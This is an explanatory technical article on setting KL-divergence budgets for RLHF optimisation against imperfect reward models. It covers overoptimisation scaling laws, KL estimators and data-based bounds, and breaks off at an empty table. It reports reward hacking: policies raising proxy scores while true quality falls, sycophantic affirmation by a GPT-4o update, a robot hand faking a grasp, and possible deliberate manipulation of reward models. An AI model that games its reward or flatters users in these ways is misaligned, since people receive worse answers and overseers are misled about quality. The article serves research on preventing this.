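# Choosing how far to optimise against a reward model when no trusted evaluator exists

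## Why there is a best stopping point, and why training does not show it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. It uses preferences because most people can say which of two answers they prefer, even though nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer. Developers collect many such preferences, fit a second model that predicts them, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score well with the second model. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) treats it as one of a longer series of training stages that now follow pretraining on text.

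The reward model is only a predictor, and it makes mistakes. A little training against it improves the responses by human standards, but a lot of training often makes them worse again, even as the predicted score keeps rising. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The best place to stop is the point where the responses stop improving and start to get worse, but a developer who has only the predicted score cannot tell when that happens.

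The common remedy is to limit how far the language model may move from its starting point. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) calls fixing such a limit in advance the consensus recipe of the research so far. The recipe does not specify what the limit should be.

### Comparisons, scores and distance

A preference comparison consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that records which response the annotator preferred. The reward model turns these labels into a scale. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and a response. The standard assumption about what the number means is the Bradley–Terry model:

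P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. If A scores one point higher than B, the formula implies that annotators pick A about 73% of the time, and a two-point lead implies 88%. Developers fit the reward model by choosing the parameters that make the collected labels most probable. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary.

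The policy is the language model being trained, which defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The reference policy is the same model before optimisation. The proxy reward is the reward model's score, which the optimiser raises. The gold reward is the quality the developer cares about.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. For one prompt it is

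KL = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where π(y) is the probability of response y under the policy, π₀(y) is its probability under the reference policy, and the sum runs over all possible responses. An average over prompts gives the figure for the whole policy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Take a prompt with only two possible responses, each of which the reference policy gives half the time. A policy that gives the first response 90% of the time has a KL divergence of 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. Now suppose that the reference policy gives the first response only 1% of the time. A policy that always gives it is log 100, or about 4.6 nats, away. Moving onto rare responses costs far more than reshuffling common ones.

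OpenAI's April 2022 blog post *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a useful way to picture larger KL divergences. If a procedure samples from the reference policy until a response falls in a chosen set, its KL divergence from that policy is minus the natural logarithm of the set's probability. At ten nats, the set makes up about one in 22,000 of the responses the reference policy would write.

The simplest optimiser, best-of-n, draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged but amounts to a new policy, whose KL divergence from the reference policy is log n − (n − 1)/n under the standard formula. The divergence is 0.64 nats for best-of-4 and about 5.9 nats for best-of-1,000. Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters step by step and typically uses more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement.

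### The experiment with a stand-in for people

Finding the turning point directly would require people to judge responses at many distances from the reference policy, for many reward models, with enough labels at each point to detect small differences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this expense by using a reward model as the gold standard instead of people. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT work. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers held back 10% of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest.

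They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, once with best-of-n and once with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. Because the gold model can score any number of responses, they could plot the whole curve of gold reward as optimisation increased. Gold reward rose to a peak and then fell, while proxy reward kept rising.

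One prompt from the best-of-n runs makes this concrete. The question was what is full of holes but still holds water, and the proxy was a small one of 12 million parameters. The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado: its proxy score was 0.90, its gold score −0.34. By 30,000 draws the winner was a sentence about potholes, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. Single prompts jump around like this, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in the average over many. (The gold model also put the pothole above the sponge, which is a reason not to take "gold" too literally.)

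The best evidence in the study is that the formula for the best-of-n curve correctly predicted results beyond the data used to choose it. Gao and colleagues chose the formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They chose the reinforcement learning formula after seeing the data, and tested it by fitting the low-KL part of each curve and extrapolating, which is a weaker check.

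The same pattern has appeared elsewhere. OpenAI reported that in settings such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats before the true objective began to decline. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the proxy was a score against a written list of criteria, and the gold score came from a different medical benchmark. Both scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near training step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the proxy went on to 72%. In the parallel run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

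Gold reward often rises and then falls with optimisation, but an imperfect reward model does not always produce this pattern. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a counterexample: if the proxy equals the gold reward plus a constant, every score is wrong, but the ranking of responses is perfect and best-of-n can never do systematic harm. The same paper cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which gold reward can also decline from the start, or decline and then improve. Whether there is a peak at which to set the budget therefore depends on where the reward model's errors lie.

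### Two curves and their peaks

Write d for the square root of the KL divergence. With gold reward measured from the reference policy's average, so that R(0) = 0, Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fit their curves well:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two optimisers and change with the reward model's size and training data. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly the damage builds up.

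For best-of-n the peak takes one line of calculus. The slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at

d* = α / (2β)

so the best KL budget is α²/(4β²), and the gold reward gained there is α²/(4β). (A figure caption in the original paper labels α/(2β) as the maximum gold score. It is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

If α = 1 and β = 0.2, round numbers chosen for illustration, then d* = 2.5, the peak is at 6.25 nats, and the gain is 1.25. Because the researchers scaled the gold scores to unit variance, that gain would be 1.25 standard deviations.

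Nobody will hit 6.25 exactly, so what matters in practice is the cost of missing. Call the gold reward lost by stopping at d instead of d* the stopping regret. Substituting α = 2βd* into the formula gives

R(d*) − R(d) = β(d − d*)²

As a share of the best possible gain, this is (d/d* − 1)², which depends on α and β only through d*. The table applies the formula to the example.

| KL budget (nats) | Approximate n | Gold gain | Share of best gain lost |
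|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 12 | 0.94 | 25% |
| 4.3 | 200 | 1.21 | 3% |
| 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 | 0% |
| 12.5 | 730,000 | 1.04 | 17% |
| 25 | 200 billion | 0 | 100% |

The curve is flat near the top, so a moderate error loses little of the gain. It is also lopsided when measured in nats. Using half the ideal budget loses about 9% of the gain, while using twice the ideal budget loses 17%. At four times the ideal budget the whole gain is gone, and beyond that the policy is worse than the unoptimised model. Best-of-n rarely gets that far because the number of samples grows exponentially with the budget, as the middle column shows, and the computing cost stops most people first.

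Reinforcement learning has no such brake. The slope of its curve is α − β log d − β, which is zero at

d* = exp(α/β − 1)

The peak's location now depends exponentially on α/β, which makes it very hard to estimate. With α/β = 3 the peak is at exp(4), about 55 nats. With α/β = 2.5 it is at exp(3), about 20 nats. Reducing the ratio by one sixth therefore reduces the number of nats at the peak by almost two thirds. The same reduction in the best-of-n example moves the peak only from 6.25 to 4.3 nats.

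This curve is also broad around its peak. Stopping at d instead of d* keeps a share (d/d*)(1 − log(d/d*)) of the best gain. If the true ratio is 3 and the developer believes it is 2.5, the policy stops at 20 nats instead of 55 and loses about 9% of that gain. If the true ratio is 2.5 and the developer believes it is 3, the policy stops at 55 nats instead of 20 and loses about 18%. So if the fitted formula holds in this range, a reinforcement learning budget can be wrong by a factor of nearly three and lose less than a fifth of the best gain. Stopping too early again loses less than stopping too late.

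The formula is an empirical choice. Gao and colleagues tried a version with log(1 + d), which behaves more sensibly at small distances, but it extrapolated substantially worse. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found some independent support for the log d formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, which covers methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements standing in for gold reward, the formula had half the fitting error of a quadratic in KL. Neither paper derives the formula from first principles, and the peak depends exponentially on two fitted constants, so its predicted location deserves some caution.

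### What α and β stand for

Why should quality fall at all? The most obvious account of an imperfect reward model, random error, does not predict it. Suppose that the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Among responses with a high proxy score, some earned it and some were lucky. On average, each extra point of proxy reward then brings

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

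points of gold reward. If the noise has a third of the variance of the gold reward, the exchange rate is three quarters. This is regressional Goodhart, a name from a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant, and it makes the proxy too optimistic. But three quarters of a point is still a gain. If this were the whole story, gold reward would climb for as long as proxy reward did.

Gao and colleagues connect this effect with α. Proxy reward grows roughly in proportion to d, and so does the first term of the gold curve, αd. The difference between the two slopes can then measure the regressional part.

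"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall in true quality to extremal Goodhart, which means failure outside the conditions in which the reward model learned. Suppose the longer answer was always better in the training comparisons. The reward model learns that longer is better, which is true over the range of lengths it has seen. The optimiser then produces answers well beyond that range, where extra length adds nothing or does harm, but the reward model's score still goes up. The further the policy moves, the more of its responses come from regions that no annotator labelled. On this account, β measures how badly the reward model fails in those regions, and its decline in larger reward models reflects better robustness. This interpretation is plausible, but the experiments did not isolate the mechanism.

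*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) makes the argument more rigorous but also finds a gap in it. The paper splits the proxy reward into true quality plus an error. If both parts are light-tailed, meaning roughly that extreme values become exponentially rare, and the error is independent of quality, then true quality keeps rising without a peak as the penalty on KL divergence shrinks, provided quality itself has no ceiling. If the error is heavy-tailed, so that enormous errors are less rare, there are policies with an arbitrarily high proxy reward, a KL divergence close to zero and no improvement in quality. A KL budget doesn't protect against such policies, because they barely differ from the starting policy.

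Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous result on random text. They also think the independence assumption probably fails in practice. Together with the falls that others have observed, these findings point towards errors that grow in the regions where optimisation takes the policy, as in the extremal account. The evidence is only suggestive, because Kwa and colleagues measured the distribution of scores, not of errors.

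α and β do not cover one other Goodhart effect, in which a policy deliberately manipulates the reward model. Gao and colleagues used policies of at most 6 billion parameters, which they judged too weak to do this, and warned that their curves may not hold for policies that can. Constants fitted on weak policies are therefore unreliable for extrapolating to much stronger ones.

### Why the training record cannot supply the constants

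We can calculate the optimisation budget from α and β. But nobody knows these values in a real training run, because they describe the gold curve and the run records only the proxy curve.

Suppose two reward models produce the same training record, with proxy reward rising as 1.2 times d. The gold curve for best-of-n has α = 1 in both cases, but β is 0.2 for the first and 0.1 for the second, so gold reward peaks at 6.25 nats for the first and 25 nats for the second. At 25 nats, the second policy is at its best, while the first has lost everything it gained. The difference comes from how the reward models err on responses that annotators have not seen, which proxy scores don't measure.

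Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory fit for the proxy scores, so their work does not supply a subtler sign of the peak in gold reward, such as a slight bend in the proxy curve. The best-of-n proxy curve looks almost straight when plotted against d, but a straight line fits badly, and the curves they fitted at low KL were systematically too low when extended to higher KL. When they applied the gold formulas to the proxy scores, the best-of-n fit gave a much smaller β. A developer who relied on that β would place the peak much too late. In the long run, proxy reward appeared to grow roughly linearly with d, with no turn to mark the peak.

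Most RLHF implementations as of 2026 subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to KL divergence, as Lambert describes, but this safeguard does not show where to stop either. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance but did not change the gold reward at any given distance, so it acted like early stopping. They caution that this result could be sensitive to the details of the training set-up. If it holds, choosing the size of the penalty amounts to choosing the budget, and the developer needs the same missing information to do it.

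A handful of trusted scores from early in a reinforcement learning run would not be enough to estimate α and β either. The curve d(α − β log d) has an infinite slope at d = 0, which no real training run can have, and "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" says the formula likely does not hold near the origin. The formula is therefore least reliable early in the run, where measurement is safest. The peak also depends exponentially on α/β, so small errors in the fit produce large errors in the optimisation budget.

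### Errors that a gold model shares

So far "error" has meant the gap between the reward model and the labels that trained it. There is also a gap between the labels and what people actually want, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work. Their set-up defines the gold model as correct, so this second gap is zero.

Some of this labelling error is fairly harmless. Annotators get tired, or choose at random between two similar answers. Aouad and colleagues simulated such noise in a new version of the experiment, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion from a different model family. They drew each label at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, and about a third of the 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones. The relation between the amount of data and the best achievable gold reward kept its general form, but the fit was somewhat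 looser. They suspect that more comparisons are needed for the noise to average out.

More data does not average out systematic error. If annotators consistently favour answers that flatter them or sound confident, a reward model trained on more of their judgements only learns that preference more exactly. Lambert cites an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, after which the model warmly affirmed a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet. He notes that preference data can reinforce such behaviour if it puts too much weight on being supportive. Gao and colleagues mention an older example, in which a simulated robot hand trained on human feedback learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball.

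A gold model trained on human comparisons reproduces the annotators' judgements, including their systematic mistakes. It will give flattering answers high scores because the annotators did, so a policy that drifts towards flattery will appear to be still improving. Let R(d) be the gold model's score and E(d) the part of it that comes from the annotators' systematic mistakes, so that true quality is R(d) − E(d). At the measured peak the slope of R is zero, so if optimisation is still increasing E there, true quality is already falling. If the true-quality curve has a single peak, that peak came earlier. That E is still increasing at the measured peak is an assumption, though a natural one when optimisation favours whatever annotators reward. Where it holds, a budget set at the measured peak is too large, even if the peak is estimated perfectly.

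## Measuring how far the policy has moved

A KL budget is only useful if two teams measuring the same policy get the same number. They can calculate the KL divergence for best-of-n directly from n, but for a policy trained by reinforcement learning they have to estimate it from samples, and the result depends on the estimator, the unit and how they drew the samples.

### The best-of-n formula

The formula log n − (n − 1)/n gives a KL divergence from the reference policy of 1.84 nats for best-of-16 and 4.55 nats for best-of-256. To derive it, we rank all the responses the reference policy could write by proxy reward and give each a position u between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). A single draw is uniformly distributed on this scale, and the best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density. Since log u averages −1/n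 there, the result is log n − (n − 1)/n. At a given n, the KL is the same whether the reward model is good or useless.

The argument assumes a continuous scale, so no response ever turns up twice. Real policies do repeat responses, and Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is then only an upper bound. In their example, there are two equally likely responses. However large n is, selection can at most return the better one every time, which is log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the reference policy. The formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and keeps growing with n.

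The bound is tight when the same response is unlikely to be sampled twice. If no response has a probability above δ, the bound is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats. For best-of-256, guaranteeing an error below 0.01 nats requires δ below about 8 in 100 million. A paragraph of free text usually meets that condition, but a yes-or-no answer, a multiple-choice letter or a stock refusal does not. For such cases, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator based on how probable the winning response was under the reference policy. They conjecture that the estimator's average never falls below the true divergence. They have not proved this, but tens of thousands of random numerical tests are consistent with it.

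The formula errs on the high side, so it gives a safe upper bound on the KL divergence produced by best-of-n. It is less reliable for finding where quality peaks, because with short responses it places the peak at too high a KL. Anyone who uses that figure in another setting will start by allowing too much divergence.

### Estimating the KL of a trained policy

It is infeasible to sum over every response a language model might write, so developers estimate the sum by sampling. They draw responses from the trained policy π, compute each one's log-probability under both π and the starting policy π₀, and average the difference, log π(y) − log π₀(y). The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. Computing it takes only one pass through each model.

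This average is correct in expectation but noisy. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* points out that it can be negative, although KL divergence never is. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, described a low-variance but biased alternative and a way to remove the bias. Here r is π₀(y)/π(y), the reference policy's probability of the sampled response divided by the trained policy's. The table compares three estimators, which code libraries often call k1, k2 and k3, on two trained policies. The reference policy gives each of two responses half the time. One trained policy gives the first response 90% of the time (a true KL of 0.368 nats) and the other gives it 55% of the time (0.0050 nats). "Spread" is the standard deviation of a single-sample estimate.

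| Estimator | Value for one response | 90% policy: mean | Spread | 55% policy: mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −log r | 0.368 | 0.66 | 0.0050 | 0.0998 |
| k2 | ½(log r)² | 0.285 | 0.34 | 0.0050 | 0.0005 |
| k3 | (r − 1) − log r | 0.368 | 0.67 | 0.0050 | 0.0007 |

k3 is unbiased because r averages exactly 1 over responses from the trained policy, so adding r − 1 changes nothing on average. Close to the reference policy it is far better than k1. To measure the 55% policy's KL to within a standard error of 10%, k1 needs about 40,000 samples and k3 needs two. For the 90% policy the advantage is gone, because r is large for the response that the trained policy now rarely gives. So k3 suits small distances, and developers usually apply it token by token, where the two models' probabilities tend to stay close.

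A developer can also avoid some of the randomness by computing the KL exactly at each position and adding up the results. This is possible because both models produce a full distribution over the next token at every position. Lambert gives example code for this alongside the simple log ratio. Statisticians use the term Rao–Blackwellisation for the general technique of replacing part of a random draw with an exact average.

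Confusing per-token KL with per-response KL causes larger errors than the choice of estimator. The KL of a response is the sum of the KL at its token positions, so an average of 0.05 nats per token over 200 tokens is 10 nats per response. Gao and colleagues plot KL per response, which the best-of-n formula also gives. Training code often logs the per-token average instead. If responses double in length while the logged average stays the same, the per-response KL doubles.

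According to the documentation for PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, the per-token estimate is unbiased only if the tokens come from the policy being scored. Tokens from an older checkpoint, or from a sampler that cuts off unlikely tokens, don't meet that condition. An average over prompts can also hide large differences between them. A mean of 6 nats could be 5 nats on 95% of prompts and 25 nats on the rest. The KL also depends on the order of the two policies. For the 90% policy, it is 0.37 nats in the usual direction and 0.51 nats in reverse.

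### Budgets, penalties, steps and samples

A developer can restrain the optimiser in four ways, but only a hard budget directly limits the measured KL. Under a hard budget, the developer estimates the KL at each checkpoint and stops training, or pulls the policy back, when the KL reaches the limit.

A penalty coefficient sets a price per nat and leaves the distance to the optimiser. For proxy reward minus λ times KL, the ideal solution is

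π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ)

where r(y) is now the proxy reward. Only the ratio r/λ matters. Suppose the two responses in the example have proxy rewards of 1 and 0. With λ = 0.455, the best policy gives the first response 90% of the time and sits at 0.37 nats. A second reward model that ranks the responses identically but scores them 2 and 0 leads, with the same λ, to a policy at 0.63 nats. A coefficient from another team's paper is therefore uninformative about distance without that team's reward scale. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses per prompt and compares each with the group's average, complicates this further. It divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group, so the overall scale cancels and the coefficient trades off against the group's spread instead.

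Limiting the number of training steps is even cruder. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps about quadruples the KL. The rate also varies between runs. Their 6-billion-parameter policy moved less than their 1.2-billion-parameter one in the same number of steps. With best-of-n, choosing n caps the KL on every prompt before sampling begins.

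Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty behaved like early stopping, but the penalty also raised the proxy reward at a given KL, so a penalised run can look more efficient on the developer's own plot while its responses are no better. Because the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, the researchers set it to zero in all their other experiments. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself, and they could not explain why this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty. They were cautious about the result and varied the penalty with only one policy size and one reward model size, so it would be rash to conclude that penalties never help.

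As of 2026, the KL penalty is still standard in RLHF, but teams choose its size themselves and some methods drop it. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, used a coefficient of 0.02 with GRPO. *A Brief Analysis of KL Approximation Methods* lists DAPO, a 2025 method for training reasoning models, as one that removes the penalty. DAPO's developers trained on mathematics problems with checkable answers, so a persuasive wrong answer received no reward. Their choice is therefore weak evidence that a team can safely drop the penalty when the reward comes from a learned model. A team that does drop it should still keep the reference policy and measure the KL, since otherwise it cannot enforce a KL budget.

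### The most that a given KL can buy

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate, before training, the highest proxy reward that a policy can reach at a given KL. The estimate relies on the ideal solution above, which is only a reweighting of the reference policy and has the highest proxy reward of any policy at the same KL.

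The method starts with a batch of reference-policy responses and their proxy rewards. For a chosen λ, each response gets a weight proportional to exp(r/λ), where r is its proxy reward and the weights sum to one. The weighted average of the rewards minus the plain average estimates the gain in proxy reward. The weighted average divided by λ, minus the logarithm of the plain average of exp(r/λ), estimates the KL. Repeating this with the same responses for many values of λ traces the curve of best achievable proxy reward against KL.

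Monteiro Paes and colleagues used 10,000 responses per prompt and found that the estimate of the gain usually settled with fewer than 1,000. It converged more slowly for small λ, which means large KL, because the formula then concentrates the weight on fewer responses. At the extreme, a single response has all the weight, so the KL estimated from m responses cannot exceed log m, which is 6.9 nats for 1,000 responses and 9.2 nats for 10,000. Describing a policy at 20 nats would take at least 485 million responses per prompt. The method therefore covers the range where best-of-n operates but misses much of the range that reinforcement learning can reach.

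The paper also corrects a common rule of thumb, that the gain in reward grows as √KL. The exact gain of the ideal policy is λ times the Jeffreys divergence, which is the sum of the KLs in the two directions. In the running example, the two KLs are 0.37 and 0.51 nats, which add up to 0.88. Multiplying by λ = 0.455 gives 0.40, which matches the rise in average reward from 0.5 to 0.9.

Mroueh and Nitsure show in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the gain in reward is at most proportional to √KL when rewards under the reference policy have sub-Gaussian tails, meaning that extreme scores are about as rare as under a normal distribution, or rarer. If the scores are exactly normal with standard deviation σ, the gain is σ√(2·KL). If the scores have a maximum, the gain must level off (in the two-response example it can never exceed 0.5). If high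 scores are more common than under a normal distribution, the gain can grow faster than √KL. The gold-reward curves that Gao and colleagues fitted are still valid, because they used √KL as a convenient axis for measured data. But the dependence on the reward distribution is a good reason not to extend a straight proxy-reward line far beyond the points it was fitted to.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared real optimisers with this ceiling on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model and giving safe answers with a 7-billion-parameter one. Best-of-n stayed close to the ceiling at every n up to 10,000, while PPO and GRPO stayed well below it, even in the best run from an extensive search over settings.

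All of these gains are in proxy reward, so the ceiling does not locate the peak in gold reward. The same weights could estimate the gain in gold reward if the developer had gold scores for the reference responses, but the developer lacks them. Near-optimal use of KL is also only as good as the proxy it targets. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the effectiveness of best-of-n depends critically on the quality of the proxy.

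### Why a budget does not carry over between optimisers

Gao and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's greater use of KL to how it searches. Best-of-n searches near the reference policy, whereas each reinforcement learning step starts from where the last one ended, so both the improvement and the later damage take more KL. Some of that movement is irrelevant to the reward. For instance, a policy can change its habits of phrasing, which increases KL without affecting quality. A KL limit taken from a best-of-n experiment would therefore stop reinforcement learning too early, while a limit taken from reinforcement learning would let best-of-n run far past its peak, if enough samples could be drawn.

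Reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling look more alike when plotted against proxy reward instead of KL, although reinforcement learning starts with a wider gap between proxy and gold reward and then peaks at a higher gold reward. KL gives clean trends within a single method, but Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare the amount of optimisation between methods.

Two optimisers can produce different policies even at equal KL. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* presents a model small enough to calculate exactly, with five possible outputs and two flawed proxies.

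| Output | Base probability | Gold reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, d and e. Proxy B overrates a, which the base policy already produces half the time. The base policy's average gold reward is 0.31. Three optimisers are applied to each proxy: best-of-n, a flexible optimiser that can reach any distribution over the five outputs, and a restricted optimiser that can only tilt probabilities along one fixed direction. The restricted optimiser is a rough stand-in for changing a prompt. The KL figures below follow from the published probabilities.

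| Optimiser | Proxy A: KL | Gold reward | Proxy B: KL | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n (n = 8 for A, 4 for B) | 1.11 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Flexible (λ = 1/6 for A, 1/20 for B) | 1.15 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Restricted (full tilt) | 1.22 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

With proxy A, best-of-n and the flexible optimiser are at or near their peaks at a little over 1 nat, so that budget suits them. Further optimisation moves them onto the bad outputs. Best-of-4,096 returns e almost every time, giving a gold reward of 0.10, whereas the restricted optimiser returns e only 11% of the time even at its maximum. With proxy B, all three give poor results by half a nat. Best-of-n and the flexible optimiser get worse from the start, so the right budget for them is zero.

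The restricted optimiser is thus safer against proxy A but not against proxy B. The risk depends on how easily an optimiser can reach the outputs that the proxy overrates, which a distance in nats doesn't measure. The model is artificial, and its flexible optimiser leaves out how neural networks learn, but one counterexample is enough to show that two policies with the same KL can carry different risks.

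### A fall in accuracy at 0.007 nats

In Sahoo and Shenk's legal-reasoning run, the policy appears to have become much less accurate while barely moving. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer yes-or-no legal questions. The proxy was a handwritten formula that rewarded case citations, legal jargon and length, and ignored whether the answer was right. From training step 15 to step 30 to step 45, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 0.500 to 0.440 to 0.333, while the logged KL rose from 0.00093 to 0.00198 to 0.00725.

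If those were per-response figures in nats, they could not account for the whole 17-point fall in accuracy. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event, such as a correct answer, can differ between two policies by at most √(KL/2). Accuracy could therefore differ from the reference policy's by at most about 2 percentage points at step 15 and 6 points at step 45, and so by at most about 8 points between the two checkpoints. Chance could explain the rest, since the fall amounts to 14 questions and the standard error on such a comparison is about 7.5 points.

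The unit of the reported KL is a more likely explanation. Sahoo and Shenk call the KL approximate and describe it as the logged value for the training batch. They don't specify the estimator or whether the figure is an average per token, which is what GRPO code commonly logs. Responses averaged 136 tokens near the start of training and later filled the 256-token limit, so if the figure is 0.00725 nats per token, the KL per response is between 1 and 1.9 nats. At 1 nat, Pinsker's inequality allows accuracy to change by up to 70 percentage points.

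By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had fallen from 0.500 to 0.072, although the KL penalty was on throughout. Almost all of the fall came from responses without a readable answer. The share of responses that stated an answer in the required format dropped from 90% to 11%. The proxy kept rewarding longer responses until they hit the token limit, which cut off the final line, where the answer belonged. Sahoo and Shenk cannot yet distinguish this truncation from a learned habit of not answering, and they ran only one model with one random seed. If the logged KL is per token, a per-response budget of 0.007 nats copied from this run would be 136 to 256 times too low.

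## Estimating a budget before training

A team usually has to set its KL budget before it has a trained policy to measure. At that point it knows how many preference comparisons it has collected, and it can run smaller experiments in which a strong reward model replaces human judges. The team can use the number of comparisons to estimate how the budget should grow with more data, but not how large it should be. The experiments give a budget in nats, though it will probably be too high.

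### What a given number of comparisons can support

Aouad and colleagues start from a simplified model. There is a large pool of possible responses, and each has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a given prompt, each response has probability p of being relevant. Annotators compare M pairs of responses. The reference policy picks among the relevant responses without regard to their reward, while the optimised policy can use the comparisons to pick better ones. With a KL budget of K, the average gain in gold reward is at most

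σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The bound combines two limits, and the lower one applies.

The first limit comes from the KL budget and is the same square-root limit that applies to any normally distributed reward. For any positive t, a standard inequality caps the gain at K/t + tσ²/2. This cap is lowest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Roughly, a budget of K nats allows picking the best of about e^K responses, and the best of e^K normal draws lies about σ√(2K) above the average.

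The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which on average at most 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about other responses, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. A policy can at best pick the best of roughly 2pM responses, and the same minimisation over t gives a limit of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). This limit holds however the team fits its reward model, and whether or not the labels are noisy.

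The two limits are equal when K is about log(2pM). Aouad and colleagues drop the constant and recommend increasing K in proportion to log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the useful data unused, while the extra optimisation under a larger budget goes into choosing among responses that the data cannot distinguish. The table shows the rule's budgets in nats.

| Comparisons (M) | p = 1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
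|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| 30,000 | 10.3 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| 300,000 | 12.6 | 8.0 | 5.7 |

Ten times the data adds 2.3 nats to the budget in every column. The size of the budget also depends on p, which nobody has measured. Aouad and colleagues call p a stylised measure of how well preference data generalise from one prompt to another. A team cannot find p by counting, because the same response almost never appears under two prompts in a real reward model's training data, and the model generalises from features of the text instead. For best-of-n with 300,000 comparisons, the budget is about 815,000 samples per prompt if p = 1 and about 815 if p = 0.001.

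Knowing p would not determine the level either. The paper also proves that a gain of the same form is achievable, but with log(p√(2M)) as the data limit. In the proof, annotators compare every pair within a set of √(2M) responses, which is enough to rank the whole set. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, that limit is 6.7 nats, half the 13.3 nats in the upper bound. The gap in nats is the same for smaller p. At p = 0.01, the limits are 2.0 and 8.7 nats.

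The theory also does not account for gold reward falling as optimisation continues. In the achievable case, the reward model gives each response its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so proxy and gold reward agree on average and extra optimisation never does harm. Gains in that case run out at roughly log(pM). A real reward model can be badly wrong about responses unlike those in its data, so gold reward may start to fall well before that point.

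### The experiments tested the height of the peak

To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues used their 70-billion-parameter gold model to make 300 comparisons of responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, so the smallest dataset covers two prompts. They ran best-of-n against each proxy on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192 (about 8 nats), and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n. They fitted straight lines to ten such peaks, plotted against √(log M), log M, √M and M in turn. The table gives R², the share of variation each line explains, for four of their ten settings. "Reweighting" means the ideal KL-penalised policy, approximated by weighting the sampled responses.

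| Proxy and labels | Optimiser | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
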